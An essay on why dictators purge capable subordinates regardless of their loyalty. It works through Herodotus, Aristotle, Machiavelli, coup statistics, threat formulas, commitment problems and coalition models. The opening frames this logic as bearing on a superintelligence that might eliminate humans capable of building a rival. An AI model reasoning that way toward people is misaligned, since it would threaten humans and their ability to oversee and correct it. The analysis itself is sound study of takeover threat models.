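# Purging people for their capability to challenge, not for disloyalty: the logic in dictatorships and its application to AI

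## What it means to purge someone for capability

Dictators sometimes remove ministers, generals and party leaders who have done nothing against them. One explanation is that a ruler judges the people around him by what they could do to him, so skill, popularity or the command of troops becomes a reason for removal in itself. The same reasoning appears in the worry that a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work) might judge humans by whether they could build a rival to it. How well the explanation fits actual dictators is an open question, because a subordinate's power also protects him from being removed.

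The idea is at least as old as a Greek story about two tyrants, or sole rulers of cities, from around 600 BC. Herodotus says in *Histories* that Periander, who had inherited Corinth from his father Cypselus, sent a messenger to ask Thrasybulus of Miletus how to govern most safely. Thrasybulus walked the messenger through a field of grain, repeatedly asking why he had come while breaking off the tallest ears and throwing them away, and gave no other answer. The messenger returned and complained that Periander had sent him to a madman who destroyed his own property. Periander understood that he should kill the leading men of Corinth, and although he had until then been a milder ruler than his father, he became a bloodier one.

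The story is poor evidence about the real Periander. Herodotus has it told by Socles, a Corinthian who is trying to talk the Spartans out of restoring a tyrant at Athens and wants tyranny to look as bad as possible. It is also unclear what made the victims stand out. A. D. Godley's translation of Herodotus (1920) describes them as "outstanding in influence or ability", while G. C. Macaulay's describes them only as "eminent". But the story shows the logic clearly, because Periander has not uncovered a plot and nobody asks whether the eminent men of Corinth were planning one. The messenger also has a point, since the tallest ears were the best of the crop and a ruler who follows the advice loses his best people.

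Aristotle tells the story twice in *Politics*, reversing the roles in Herodotus, so that Periander cuts the corn and Thrasybulus receives the advice. Crediting the advice to either tyrant is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and the argument is the same in both versions.

In Book III Aristotle declines to condemn the advice outright. He argues that oligarchies and democracies do the same thing, and that ostracism, by which Athenians banished a powerful citizen for a fixed term, works in much the same way. Strong states, he adds, treat weaker ones similarly. The Athenians humbled Samos, Chios and Lesbos, in breach of their agreements, as soon as they had a firm grip on their empire, and the kings of Persia repeatedly cut down the Medes and Babylonians, who had once ruled empires. Aristotle even sees some justice in the practice, comparing it to a chorus trainer's refusal to admit a singer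 louder and finer than all the others together. But he would prefer a constitution that never needed such a remedy, and he objects to banishing a person who stands out for virtue, whom he thinks the citizens should obey.

Book V is more useful on motive. Aristotle writes there that tyrants destroy the notables as rivals who obstruct their power. He adds that conspiracies come from men of that class, who want either to rule or to escape being ruled. He gives these reasons in one sentence, but they are different. A notable is a rival because of his position. The point about plots infers what he wants from his class, since conspirators tend to be notables and so every notable is suspect. Either reason can lead a tyrant to kill a man who has done nothing. But trusting a notable would give a tyrant grounds to spare him only if the tyrant's motive was fear of plots, not rivalry as such.

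### Insiders, purges and coups

Periander's victims were prominent citizens, and Herodotus does not say whether any of them helped him govern. Modern research on dictatorship mostly studies people who help the ruler govern. In this research, "an elite" can mean one person inside the ruling group who holds real power of his own, such as a minister, a general or a party leader. Goldring and Matthews, in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, describe dictatorships as ruled by "constellations of elites" whose interests vary and sometimes compete. The ruling coalition is the ruler together with the elites whose support keeps him in power. A coup is an illegal attempt by insiders to remove the ruler.

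A purge is the forced removal of a member of the ruling group from all positions of power, with or without further punishment. Scholars disagree on this definition. Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, explains that some count a removal as a purge only if the victim goes to prison or dies, while others include dismissals and even demotions. He prefers to treat a purge as two decisions. The ruler first chooses whether to demote the target to a lesser office or expel him from every post. If the ruler expels him, the second choice is whether to leave him alone or punish him with exile, prison or death. The definition used here covers expulsion, with or without punishment, but not demotion. The choice of definition affects any count of purges, and purges are only part of how dictators handle the people around them. Baturo and Olar (2026), who study dismissals and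 reshuffles alongside purges, conclude that dictators survive through more mundane management of elites than the usual accounts of conflict imply.

Records of how dictators fell can show whether a ruler has reason to worry about insiders, who are far outnumbered by the people outside the palace. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He excluded natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

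| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every case in the top row a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so he counts both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Coups remain the most common of these exits when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

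The 68% covers only dictators who fell by nonconstitutional means. They were about two thirds of all dictators in the period, according to McGovern (2016), *Dictators Who Dominate*, which uses Svolik's data. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all dictators removed by insiders, a little under half. Archigos, a different dataset of national leaders, yields a smaller count, but coups still account for more than half of its roughly 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

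So a dictator has good reason to watch his own coalition more closely than the crowd, though he cannot learn from the figures which member to watch. The figures also cover only successful coups, against rulers who were already purging or buying off the people they feared, so they do not reliably measure the danger a ruler would face if he left his elites alone. They would understate that danger if purges prevent coups and overstate it if purges provoke them.

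### Conduct, intention and capability

A ruler might remove a general for his conduct, his intentions or his capability. Conduct is what the general has done, such as writing letters to recruit officers for a coup, which the secret police then found. Intention is whether he wants to challenge the ruler, now or later. For example, the ruler may have executed the general's brother and assume that the general wants revenge. Capability is whether the general has the means to remove, replace or defeat the ruler. If he commands the divisions nearest the capital and his soldiers adore him, the ruler may purge him for that alone.

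Conduct, intention and capability differ in how easily a ruler can observe them. Conduct can provide evidence of disloyalty, meaning acts or communications that show a person is working against the ruler. An accusation alone doesn't count as evidence, because a ruler who fears a man's popularity can simply call him a traitor. Intention is private, and even a man who is sincerely loyal today may not know what he will want in five years. Capability is comparatively easy to observe, since a ruler knows who commands which troops and can usually find out whom the party cadres like.

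Defence analysts have a standard way of putting intention and capability together. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer on the Cold War arms race, which has this expression:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was writing about states and disarmament, and the equation is shorthand, since nobody has units for either quantity. But multiplying the two does imply that if either is zero, so is the threat. Greenhough's example is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat disappeared because the intention did, not because anyone had removed the weapons. McGovern makes the same distinction in his account of dictators. A ruler can share power and money with his allies so that they don't want to remove him, or he can make them unable to. Purges are a way of doing the second, and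 McGovern argues that the rulers who last longest strike at "friends and enemies alike" until less concentrated power is left for anyone to use against them.

Applied to a ruler and his elites, Singer's formula gives the threat from each person as C × I, where C is the person's estimated capability and I is his estimated intention, read as the chance that he would move against the ruler if he could. A ruler who cannot tell what his elites want gives everyone the same value of I, p. The threat from each person is then p × C, so ranking people by threat is the same as ranking them by capability.

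Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the result does and doesn't depend on. Let a general have a capability of 9, a finance minister 5 and the keeper of the archives 1. If the ruler gives each of them one chance in ten of wanting to move against him, the threats are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If he is a trusting man and thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the numbers shrink to a tenth of that and the order stays the same. So the ruler doesn't have to be paranoid for the general to come out on top. His level of suspicion affects whether he thinks anyone is worth purging, but not who is first in line. (If p is exactly zero there is no threat from anybody, and no ranking.)

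Information about individuals does change the order. Suppose the ruler learns something that raises his estimate of the minister's chance of turning to three in ten, while the general's stays at one in ten. The minister now scores 1.5 against the general's 0.9. The less capable of two people is the greater threat only if the ratio of their estimated chances of turning is larger than the ratio of their capabilities. The general is 1.8 times as capable, so the minister has to look more than 1.8 times as likely to turn. Capability will decide most comparisons when it differs enormously and the ruler knows little about loyalty, but it may decide very few when he knows his people well and they are roughly equal in power.

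The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that everyone's intention is equal, because capability and intention may be connected. Aristotle thought bold men in high military command were the most likely to attack a monarch, since "courage is emboldened by power". Similarly, Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge their adversaries, discusses growth in military capability as one of the signs from which they infer intentions. If intention rises with capability, the ranking keeps its order and the gaps between people widen. But intention could also fall as capability rises. A general with wealth, honours and a large army may be too comfortable to gamble them on a coup. Aristotle also says that people who excel in virtue have the best right to rebel and are the least inclined to do it. By Singer's formula, a man who is twice as capable as his colleague but less than half as likely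 to turn on the ruler is the smaller threat, so purging him first would be a mistake.

### Two claims about who is purged

The corn-field story combines two claims that are worth separating. The weaker claim is that capability makes a member of the elite more likely to be purged. The stronger claim is that this is true whether or not the person is loyal. If two generals are equally loyal, the abler or better placed one is in more danger, and the same is true if both are disloyal.

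Even the weaker claim is not obvious. In its favour, *To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) argues that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who joined the ruling body when the regime began and so did not owe their places to an established ruler, because these elites are more powerful. But ranking people by threat leaves out their value to the ruler. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2024), which studies dictators who came to power through coups, points out that elites who command armed force help a dictator against threats from outside the regime, so the dictator loses more by purging them. The general with a capability of 9 could be both the most dangerous man in the country and the one the ruler most needs.

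The stronger claim needs much more evidence, because a researcher has to compare equally loyal people and nobody records loyalty. If powerful elites fall more often than weak ones, rulers may be purging for capability. But if Aristotle is right that power emboldens people, the same pattern could appear because rulers purge only the disloyal and the powerful are disloyal more often. Official charges don't settle which explanation is right, because a ruler has a strong incentive to present a purge for capability as a punishment for treason.

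Individual cases look more promising, but they can also mislead. A historian may establish from the archives that a purged general never plotted against anyone, but the general's innocence doesn't show why the ruler removed him. The ruler may have sincerely believed he was a traitor, in which case he acted on a mistaken estimate of the general's intentions. To support the stronger claim that the general was purged for his capability, a case needs some evidence of what the ruler thought, ideally that he regarded the general as loyal and removed him anyway.

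Singer's formula also shows how purging a man believed to be loyal could make sense. If a ruler were certain that the man would never turn on him, the man's estimated intention would be zero, and he would not be a threat, however capable he was. A ruler who purges him must therefore have some doubt that the man is loyal now or will stay loyal.

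## Why loyalty does not protect a powerful ally

A ruler gains nothing by purging a useful ally who would have stayed loyal, so both want the ruler to know that the ally is loyal. But this is hard to establish, because disloyal allies also profess loyalty, and an ally who is sincere today may turn against the ruler in a few years. Neither side can make a binding promise either, so an ally who expects a purge has reason to strike first, which gives the ruler more reason to purge him.

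### Oaths, and how long they last

The political scientist Stephen Haber pointed out that loyal and disloyal followers both have every reason to profess loyalty. Suppose a ruler has a thousand officers, 50 of them disloyal, and asks them all to swear an oath. If they all swear, the chance that any one of them is disloyal is still one in twenty. A longer or more grovelling oath doesn't help as long as the disloyal officers are willing to swear it too.

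Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proves a similar result about states. In his model, one state knows how much a war would cost it, and a second state has to guess that cost before deciding how much to demand. The first state can announce anything it likes before the demand is made. As long as the second state doesn't choose its demand at random, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. If some announcement won better terms, the first state would make it whatever its true costs, so the second state would have no reason to believe it.

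Even if a ruler knows that a general is loyal today, the general may turn later. If the chance of that is 2 percent each year, the chance that he turns within ten years is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10), and within twenty years it is about 33 percent. Ordinary events could be enough to turn him. The ruler might promote a rival over him, or fall ill and start everyone thinking about the succession. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models loyalty this way, as a level that the subordinate chooses anew in each period and that determines the dictator's chance of survival.

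The 18 percent is a reason to purge the general today only if his turn would be hard to see, or if he would be harder to remove by the time it happened. If the ruler could see him turn and still remove him in time, the ruler would do better to wait and benefit from his years of good service.

### Striking first

Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, their survey of research on dictatorship, that subordinates organise coups because they want power themselves or just because they fear that the dictator will consider them a threat.

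Even a contented general could turn on the ruler if he feared a purge. Suppose he values the ruler's job at 100, his present position at 80, and being purged or failing in a coup at 0. If a coup has a 60 percent chance of success, attempting one is worth 60 to him, so he stays put while he feels safe. But if he thinks the chance of a purge is more than 25 percent, staying is worth less than 60 and a coup is the better choice. A courtier who values these outcomes the same way but has only an 8 percent chance of success would have to think a purge more than 90 percent likely before he attempted a coup. It therefore takes much less fear to turn the general, which gives a ruler who knows this another reason to worry about him.

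The ruler and the general would both be better off if the ruler could promise not to purge and the general could promise not to rebel, but nobody can hold them to those promises later. This is called a commitment problem. Egorov and Sonin point out that a dictator cannot punish a traitor who has already overthrown him. Nor can a general enforce the ruler's promise once the ruler has had him killed. A 2008 model by Roger Myerson, which Egorov and Sonin summarise, offers a partial solution on the ruler's side. In it, the leader accepts limits on his power, and his lieutenants support him only while he observes them. That could make the general feel safer, but it does not hold the general to his own promise.

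### When a purge is worth its cost

Singer's formula applies naturally to coups, with intention as the chance that a person attempts one and capability as the chance that he succeeds if he does. Their product is the chance that he overthrows the ruler. For example, a ruler might have a fairly loyal general and a much less loyal courtier, with losing power counted as a loss of 100.

| | Chance he tries | Chance he succeeds if he tries | Danger to the ruler | Expected loss |
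| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 5% | 60% | 3% | 3 |
| Courtier | 25% | 8% | 2% | 2 |

The courtier is five times as likely as the general to challenge the ruler, but the general is seven and a half times as likely to succeed if he tries, so the general is more dangerous even though he is more loyal.

Whether the ruler should purge either of them depends on what a purge costs. He loses the man's services, for one thing, and he frightens everyone else. The rule is to purge if

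intention × capability × the ruler's loss > the cost of removal.

At a cost of 2.5, the ruler purges the general and keeps the courtier. At a cost of 5, he keeps them both.

How much a ruler would lose if overthrown isn't fixed either. A ruler who can expect a comfortable exile has less to lose than one whose enemies will hang him, and purges can make the second fate more likely. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper that models how dictatorships slide into disastrous decisions, argues that repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose later, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence. In the example, if the loss rises from 100 to 200, the ruler's expected loss from keeping the general becomes 6, and he purges him even if doing so loses him 5.

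The left side of the rule overstates what the ruler gains, because someone else has to command the army after the purge. If the new commander is as likely to try a coup as the old one and has a 40 percent chance of success, the danger falls from 3 percent to 2, a reduction of 1 percentage point instead of 3. Purging for capability works better when the capability is personal, like a famous victor's reputation, than when it comes with the office.

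The calculation so far treats removing either man as equally harmful to the ruler, which is probably wrong. Two guards can arrest a courtier, but arresting a general may start a mutiny and leave the border undefended. Suppose the harm is proportional to the man's capability, at 7 times the chance that his coup would succeed. Removing the general then does 4.2 of harm, more than the threat of 3 he poses, while removing the courtier does 0.56, less than his threat of 2. The ruler now keeps the general and purges the courtier.

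If the cost of removing an ally is proportional to his capability, capability appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out. The ruler should then purge anyone whose chance of trying, multiplied by the ruler's loss, is greater than 7. Capability counts against an ally only if the cost of removing him rises more slowly than the danger he poses. If it rises faster, power protects him, as some data on elite careers suggest. The argument from loyalty's unreliability is therefore incomplete without some idea of how hard it is to remove powerful allies.

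### Machiavelli's victorious captain

In the *Discourses* chapter *Whether a people or a prince is the more ungrateful*, Niccolò Machiavelli asks why rulers mistreat commanders who have just become more powerful by winning wars for them. He thinks a prince who does this out of greed has no excuse, but one who does it out of suspicion may have some. A captain who conquers new territory also gains a reputation among his own soldiers, the enemy and the prince's subjects. The victory immediately makes the prince suspicious, and some arrogant word or act by the captain is sure to make the suspicion worse. The prince then looks for a way to kill the captain or destroy his reputation, for example by attributing the victory to luck or the enemy's cowardice.

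Machiavelli describes two rulers who took away a victorious general's means of rebellion, though he accuses neither general of plotting. Antonius Primus beat two armies and took Rome for Vespasian, whose deputy promptly took away his command and then, gradually, the rest of his authority. Machiavelli says Antonius went to Vespasian, was received coldly and killed himself in despair. Gonsalvo of Cordova conquered Naples for Ferdinand of Aragon. Ferdinand came to Naples, took away his army and then his fortresses, and brought him back to Spain, where he died in disgrace.

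Machiavelli considers a captain's intentions only through a general assumption that "men are by nature ambitious as well as jealous". If this is true of every captain, the prince has only capability to go by. Machiavelli excuses the Roman republic on the same grounds for its treatment of Scipio, who had beaten Rome's greatest enemy while still young. Cato declared that no city was free if its magistrates feared one of its citizens. Hoffpauir reads Machiavelli as not only excusing such treatment but holding that an uncorrupted republic should harm those who benefit it. But Machiavelli also saw the danger in this, since he says that in a corrupt Rome Caesar took by force what ingratitude had denied him.

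In the next chapter, *How princes and commonwealths may avoid the vice of ingratitude*, he gives the captain two choices. He can leave his command immediately after the victory, put himself in the prince's hands and avoid any show of ambition. Or he can keep for himself what he has won, by courting his soldiers, making friends with neighbouring rulers, garrisoning towns with his own men and buying or getting rid of the army's chief officers. Machiavelli expects most captains to do neither, because people don't know how to be wholly good or wholly bad, and the prince crushes them while they hesitate.

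The option of rebelling makes things worse for a captain who would rather resign. Machiavelli recommends rebellion to a captain who sees no safety in resigning, even if he was loyal to the prince when he set out. A prince who understands this has to consider whether his captain trusts him, as well as whether the captain is a decent man.

Machiavelli's remedy for the prince is to lead his own armies and keep the glory. A republic can't do this, so he recommends Rome's practice of having so many good commanders that each was a check on the others. Under the purge rule, a captain surrounded by able rivals is safer because he is less likely to succeed in a coup, which is the only effect Machiavelli mentions. But such a captain is also easier to replace, so less is lost by purging him.

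### Why good motives may not be enough

Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell (*War as a Commitment Problem*, 2006) explain the logic more exactly for war between states. War destroys things both sides want, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they give for why states sometimes can't reach it is that no higher authority can enforce a deal. A dictator and his general are in much the same position, since no authority stands above the dictator.

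Fearon uses two gunslingers to show what happens when striking first gives a large advantage. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and can't retaliate. Let a side's chance of winning be *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second. If *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as shares of what they are fighting over, no peaceful division will last, because at least one side will always do better by attacking.

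Fearon doubts that states often reach this extreme. He says that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first didn't reason like this, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. The extreme seems more likely within a dictatorship, because a general has almost no chance of winning once the guards have arrested him.

A more awkward objection to applying the story to loyal allies is that the gunslingers *want* to shoot each other. A loyal general would strike only if he expected a purge, and a ruler who values him would purge him only if he expected a coup. Fearon thinks two states in that position should be able to talk their way out of it, and he is probably right if both sides know that this is their position. But the ruler may be facing an ambitious general, who would give the same reassurances as a loyal one. So each man's fear is most likely to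 increase the other's when neither can tell whether the other would strike only out of fear.

In Fearon's model, preventive war can happen even when both sides understand each other perfectly, including their motives. One side is growing stronger and can't commit to not using its strength later. The declining side attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

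Powell shows how large the shift in power has to be. Let Δ be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning a fight, and *d* the share of the prize that a fight destroys. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side fights now whenever

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose that a general would have a 10 percent chance of winning a fight with the ruler today, and that a fight would destroy 10 percent of what they are fighting over. By fighting now, the ruler can expect 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent of the total. If he waits and the general returns from a great victory with a 50 percent chance, the ruler has to give him 45 percent to keep the peace and keeps only 55 percent, so he does better by fighting now. Even if the general offered him everything until then, the brief gain would not make up for the permanent loss. If the general's chance would rise only to 15 percent, the ruler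 does better by waiting, because he keeps 86.5 percent. Fighting now becomes the better choice when the general's chance would rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If removing the general destroyed only 2 percent of the total, a rise of just over 2 points would be enough.

Powell finds the same mechanism in a model of coups, so it is reasonable to apply it to domestic politics. But it supports a narrower claim than "purge the strong", because it depends on a large and rapid *change* in power. This mechanism gives a ruler no reason to act against a general who for twenty years has had a 50 percent chance of winning a coup. It does apply to Machiavelli's captain, and Machiavelli says the Romans were suspicious of Scipio partly because his victories were so sudden.

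Fearon notes that a rising side can sometimes remove the motive to attack it by giving up the sources of its new strength. Machiavelli's captain does this when he resigns, and the generals of the Chinese emperor Song Taizu are said to have done it after a banquet. This works only for strength that can be handed over, such as an army, and not for the captain's popularity.

### Could the ruler find out who is loyal?

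This argument may understate what rulers can do. They have spies, appoint relatives, hold their generals' families hostage, and have known some of their allies for thirty years. If these advantages reveal or change their allies' intentions, capability should matter less.

First, spies can seriously weaken the capability rule. Suppose the ruler's informers report 80 percent of disloyal officers and wrongly report 10 percent of loyal ones. Among the thousand officers, 50 of whom are traitors, they report 40 traitors and 95 innocent men. They clear the other 865, of whom only 10, or 1.2 percent, are disloyal. The danger from a general they clear falls from 3 percent to about 0.7 percent, well below the courtier's 2 percent. If they clear the courtier too, the general is again slightly more dangerous, but both fall below the 2.5 percent that would justify a purge. If they report the courtier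 instead, his danger rises to nearly 6 percent and the ruler purges him. The ruler is now choosing whom to purge by report rather than by capability, though most of the people reported are innocent.

But the reports go out of date. If a cleared general has a 2 percent chance of turning each year, the chance that he is disloyal returns to the original 5 percent after about two years, so the ruler has to keep paying for surveillance. Powell describes the equivalent choice for states, which may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. If watching the general costs 0.5 a year and the ruler discounts the future at 10 percent a year, watching him forever costs about 5 in today's terms. A ruler who could purge him for 2.5 might prefer to do that.

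A ruler's informers may also be unreliable. Egorov and Sonin (2024) argue that intelligence services and other bodies that should inform an authoritarian ruler fail to do so, and that their structure often produces the opposite result. Their later survey adds that a ruler who relies on secret services is in effect sharing power with them, so the people who watch the generals become another powerful ally to worry about. Egorov and Sonin give the example of Nicolae Ceausescu, who called a mass meeting in December 1989 to show off his support. He was visibly surprised by the crowd's anger and had apparently also misjudged his army and security services. Hosni Mubarak seemed unaware of his unpopularity, even among the Egyptian elite, the day before he fell. Both examples are of rulers who failed, though, and plots that a competent secret police stopped in time tend to go unrecorded.

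A ruler's brother may have good reason to be loyal because he expects to fall if the ruler does, but kinship may also give him the best claim to take the ruler's place.

Hostages are more promising because they change what the ally wants to do, so the ruler doesn't have to know his intentions. Suppose the general who values his position at 80 and a coup at 60 would lose his children if he attempted any coup. If he puts that loss at 40, a coup is worth only 20 to him. He now stays loyal until he thinks the chance of a purge is above 75 percent, up from 25 percent. The ruler therefore has less reason to fear him. This works only if the ruler would have time to harm the hostages, so it is weakest against a commander who could take the palace in an hour.

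Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja have been working on a model of the lasting relationship between a dictator and a right-hand man who can try to replace him. How much a long record of loyalty should reassure a ruler depends on what the ally could have done during it. Thirty years of loyalty from a man who never commanded a regiment are weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A general who could have seized the capital at any time in the past ten years, and didn't, has given much better evidence of loyalty. His past capability is a reason to trust him, because a disloyal man would probably have used it.

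Even if a ruler knew his allies' motives perfectly, not all of them would be safe, though one who would never use his power against the ruler on any terms would be. A more ordinary ally may be content with his present share, but if his power is growing quickly, he will ask for more once the ruler can no longer refuse. In Fearon's model, this gives the ruler reason to strike even though the ally has hidden nothing.

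## How coalitions remove their strongest member

A ruler can seldom remove a powerful man without help, and the people who help him must consider which of them will be next. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in its final form as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, a coalition sometimes removes its strongest member because he is the strongest, but whether it does depends on how evenly the others share the rest of the power.

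### Finding the group that lasts

Each member of the coalition has a number for his power, which could stand for the soldiers or followers he can bring to a fight. Members who act together add up their numbers. A group *M* can throw everyone else out of a coalition *X* if

power of *M* > α × power of *X*,

where α is a fixed share of at least one half. Majority rule is α = 1/2. Anyone the group throws out loses all his power for good, and the remaining members can then turn on each other in the same way.

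Everyone wants to be in the group that is left at the end, and wants that group to have as little total power as possible, because each member's share of the spoils equals his share of the group's power. The winners can't credibly promise each other that the first purge will be the last. So anyone invited to join a purge has to consider whether the winning group would be stable. It is stable if it contains no smaller stable group powerful enough to purge the rest.

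That definition sounds circular, but the inner group is always smaller than the outer one, so it is possible to start with single people and work upwards:

1. A person on his own is stable, since nobody is left to throw him out.
2. Go through the pairs, then the groups of three, and so on. Each group is stable unless it contains a smaller stable group with more than the share α of its power.
3. On reaching the full coalition, list the stable groups that could win inside it. If there are none, everyone stays.
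4. If there are several, the one with the least total power becomes the final ruling coalition. Its members all prefer it to the alternatives, which would either leave them out or give them a smaller share, and together they have enough power to impose it.

Under majority rule, a pair is stable only if its members are exactly equal in power, because otherwise the stronger has more than half the power and can throw out the weaker. Three people of unequal power are stable if none of them has more power than the other two combined. A third person therefore protects the weaker of the first two. Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

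### Who is thrown out

Suppose four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and a group needs more than half the total power, or more than 11 out of 22, to win. The strongest member can't win alone, but the three weaker members can win together because they have 12 between them. Their group is stable because the member with 5 can't outweigh the other two, who have 7 combined. Any group of three that includes the strongest member is unstable, because he would have more than half its power and could throw out the other two. So the three weaker members remove him.

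If the four members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the same alliance of the three weakest against the strongest would win, by 13 to 10. But the member with 7 would then outweigh the other two combined, so they have no reason to help him. The members with 4, 7 and 10 form a stable group, since 10 is less than 4 + 7, and they remove the member with 2. He is the weakest of the four and threatens nobody, but the others can manage without him and would rather not share with him.

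With four members of unequal power, the rule reduces to two conditions for removing the strongest: the other three must together outweigh him, and none of those three can outweigh the other two combined. Both conditions hold in the first example. In the other example, the second condition fails because the member with power 7 outweighs the two weaker members combined.

A man's chances don't simply get worse as he becomes more powerful, either. Keep the 3, 4 and 5 and vary the power of the fourth member:

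| Fourth member's power | Final ruling coalition | What happens to him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3, 4, 5 | The others remove him |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | He stays, and the 5 goes |
| 10 | 3, 4, 5 | The others remove him |
| 13 | 13 | He removes all the others |

If he starts at 10, he could save himself by giving up most of his power, or by gaining enough to rule alone. A small gain, say from 10 to 11, wouldn't help him.

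The share needed to win also matters. If a group needs more than 60 percent of the total power instead of half, the 3, 4 and 5 can no longer remove the 10, because their combined 12 is only 55 percent of the total of 22. The 3, 4 and 10 do have enough, and their group is now stable because the 10 has 59 percent of its power, just short of what he needs to throw out his partners. So they remove the 5, and the strongest member survives.

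### Stalin's death and Beria's fall

If a fifth member with a power of 20 joins, making the powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, nobody is removed. The total is 42 and a group needs more than 21 to win, so the strongest member can't quite win alone. The other four have 22 between them and could remove him, but the member with 10 won't join them, because the three weakest would then remove him too. The strongest member can't recruit anyone for a smaller purge either, because removing even the weakest member would give him more than half of the remaining power, and he could then remove everyone else.

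If the member with strength 20 dies, though, the coalition is back to members with strengths 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the other three remove the strongest, even though he is no stronger than before and may have done nothing new. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet security police. Joseph Stalin died in March 1953. Beria's colleagues had him arrested in June, and he was shot in December after a trial on charges that included treason.

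The comparison illustrates the mechanism but barely tests it. Nobody measured Beria's power as 10, and if the survivors' powers had been 2, 4, 7 and 10, the model would have predicted that he stayed. His colleagues also had reasons to fear his intentions, because he had run the police for Stalin for years. His fall fits a purge for suspected intentions just as well as a purge for capability.

The model's only inputs are each person's power and the share needed to win. It treats a member with a power of 10 the same whether they have plotted for years or never thought of it. This does not show that real rulers ignore intentions, because the model assumes all members have the same intention, which is to throw out a partner whenever they gain by it.

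In a coalition of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the others would remove the 10 even if they were certain that he would never turn on them. The 5 gets 23 percent of the spoils if everyone stays and 42 percent if the 10 goes, and the 3 and the 4 gain in the same proportion. No other winning group has as little combined strength as these three, so none would give them larger shares. They want the 10's share, so unlike a ruler who goes by Singer's formula, they don't need to doubt his loyalty to remove him.

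### What the numbers leave out

In the model, the members of the coalition know each other's power exactly, but small mistakes about it could change who is removed. If the 7 in the second example were really a 5, the powers would be 2, 4, 5 and 10, and the three weaker members would remove the 10. With the 7, the 10 helps to remove the 2. A minister who misjudged a colleague's power could therefore join the wrong side. Ministers might also have good reason to look weaker than they are.

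The members with power 3, 4 and 5 have a combined power of 12 only if they can agree, keep the plan secret and act together. If there is a good chance that one of them will warn the member with power 10, the other two may prefer to leave him alone. Different kinds of power also don't necessarily add up. A secret police chief may be able to ruin any one of his colleagues but be unable to stop a few army officers with pistols who are already in the building.

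The assumption that removed members never return fits executions better than dismissals. Deng Xiaoping lost his posts twice and came back both times, the second time to become China's most powerful leader. If the member with power 10 keeps his friends in the army after the vote, the members with power 3, 4 and 5 have made an enemy who is still powerful.

The model also has no separate ruler, only members with more or less power, and a member's contribution to the regime doesn't count in his favour. Even the general who is the best defence against a foreign invasion counts only as a powerful member whom the others would rather not share with. The model therefore suits a junta or a politburo after the leader's death better than it suits an established dictator who needs his generals.

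### A three-way duel

A puzzle about a three-way duel, or "truel", has a similar result, and the weaker players don't need to agree on anything. Three people fight until one is left. A hits his target one time in three, B hits two times in three and C never misses. They fire in the order A, B, C, and each may choose a target or fire into the air. D. Marc Kilgour worked out the general theory of truels, and he and Steven Brams explained it for a wider audience in *The Truel* (1997). *Quantum two and three person duels*, by Flitney and Abbott, uses this case to introduce Kilgour's results.

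B and C should aim at each other, because each would rather face A in the final duel. A should waste his first shot. B then fires at C and has a 2/3 chance of hitting him. If B misses, C kills B. So after one round exactly one of B and C is alive, and it is A's turn.

To finish the calculation, let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the chance that a person with accuracy *x* wins a two-person duel when he fires first against someone with accuracy *y*. He either hits at once, or both miss and they start again. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, writes this as

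*f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) *f*(*x*, *y*),

which gives *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* / (*x* + *y* − *xy*).

Against B, A's chance is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 − 2/9) = 3/7. Against C he gets one shot, so his chance is 1/3. The chances of surviving the whole fight are therefore:

- A: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 40 percent
- B: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38 percent
- C: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22 percent

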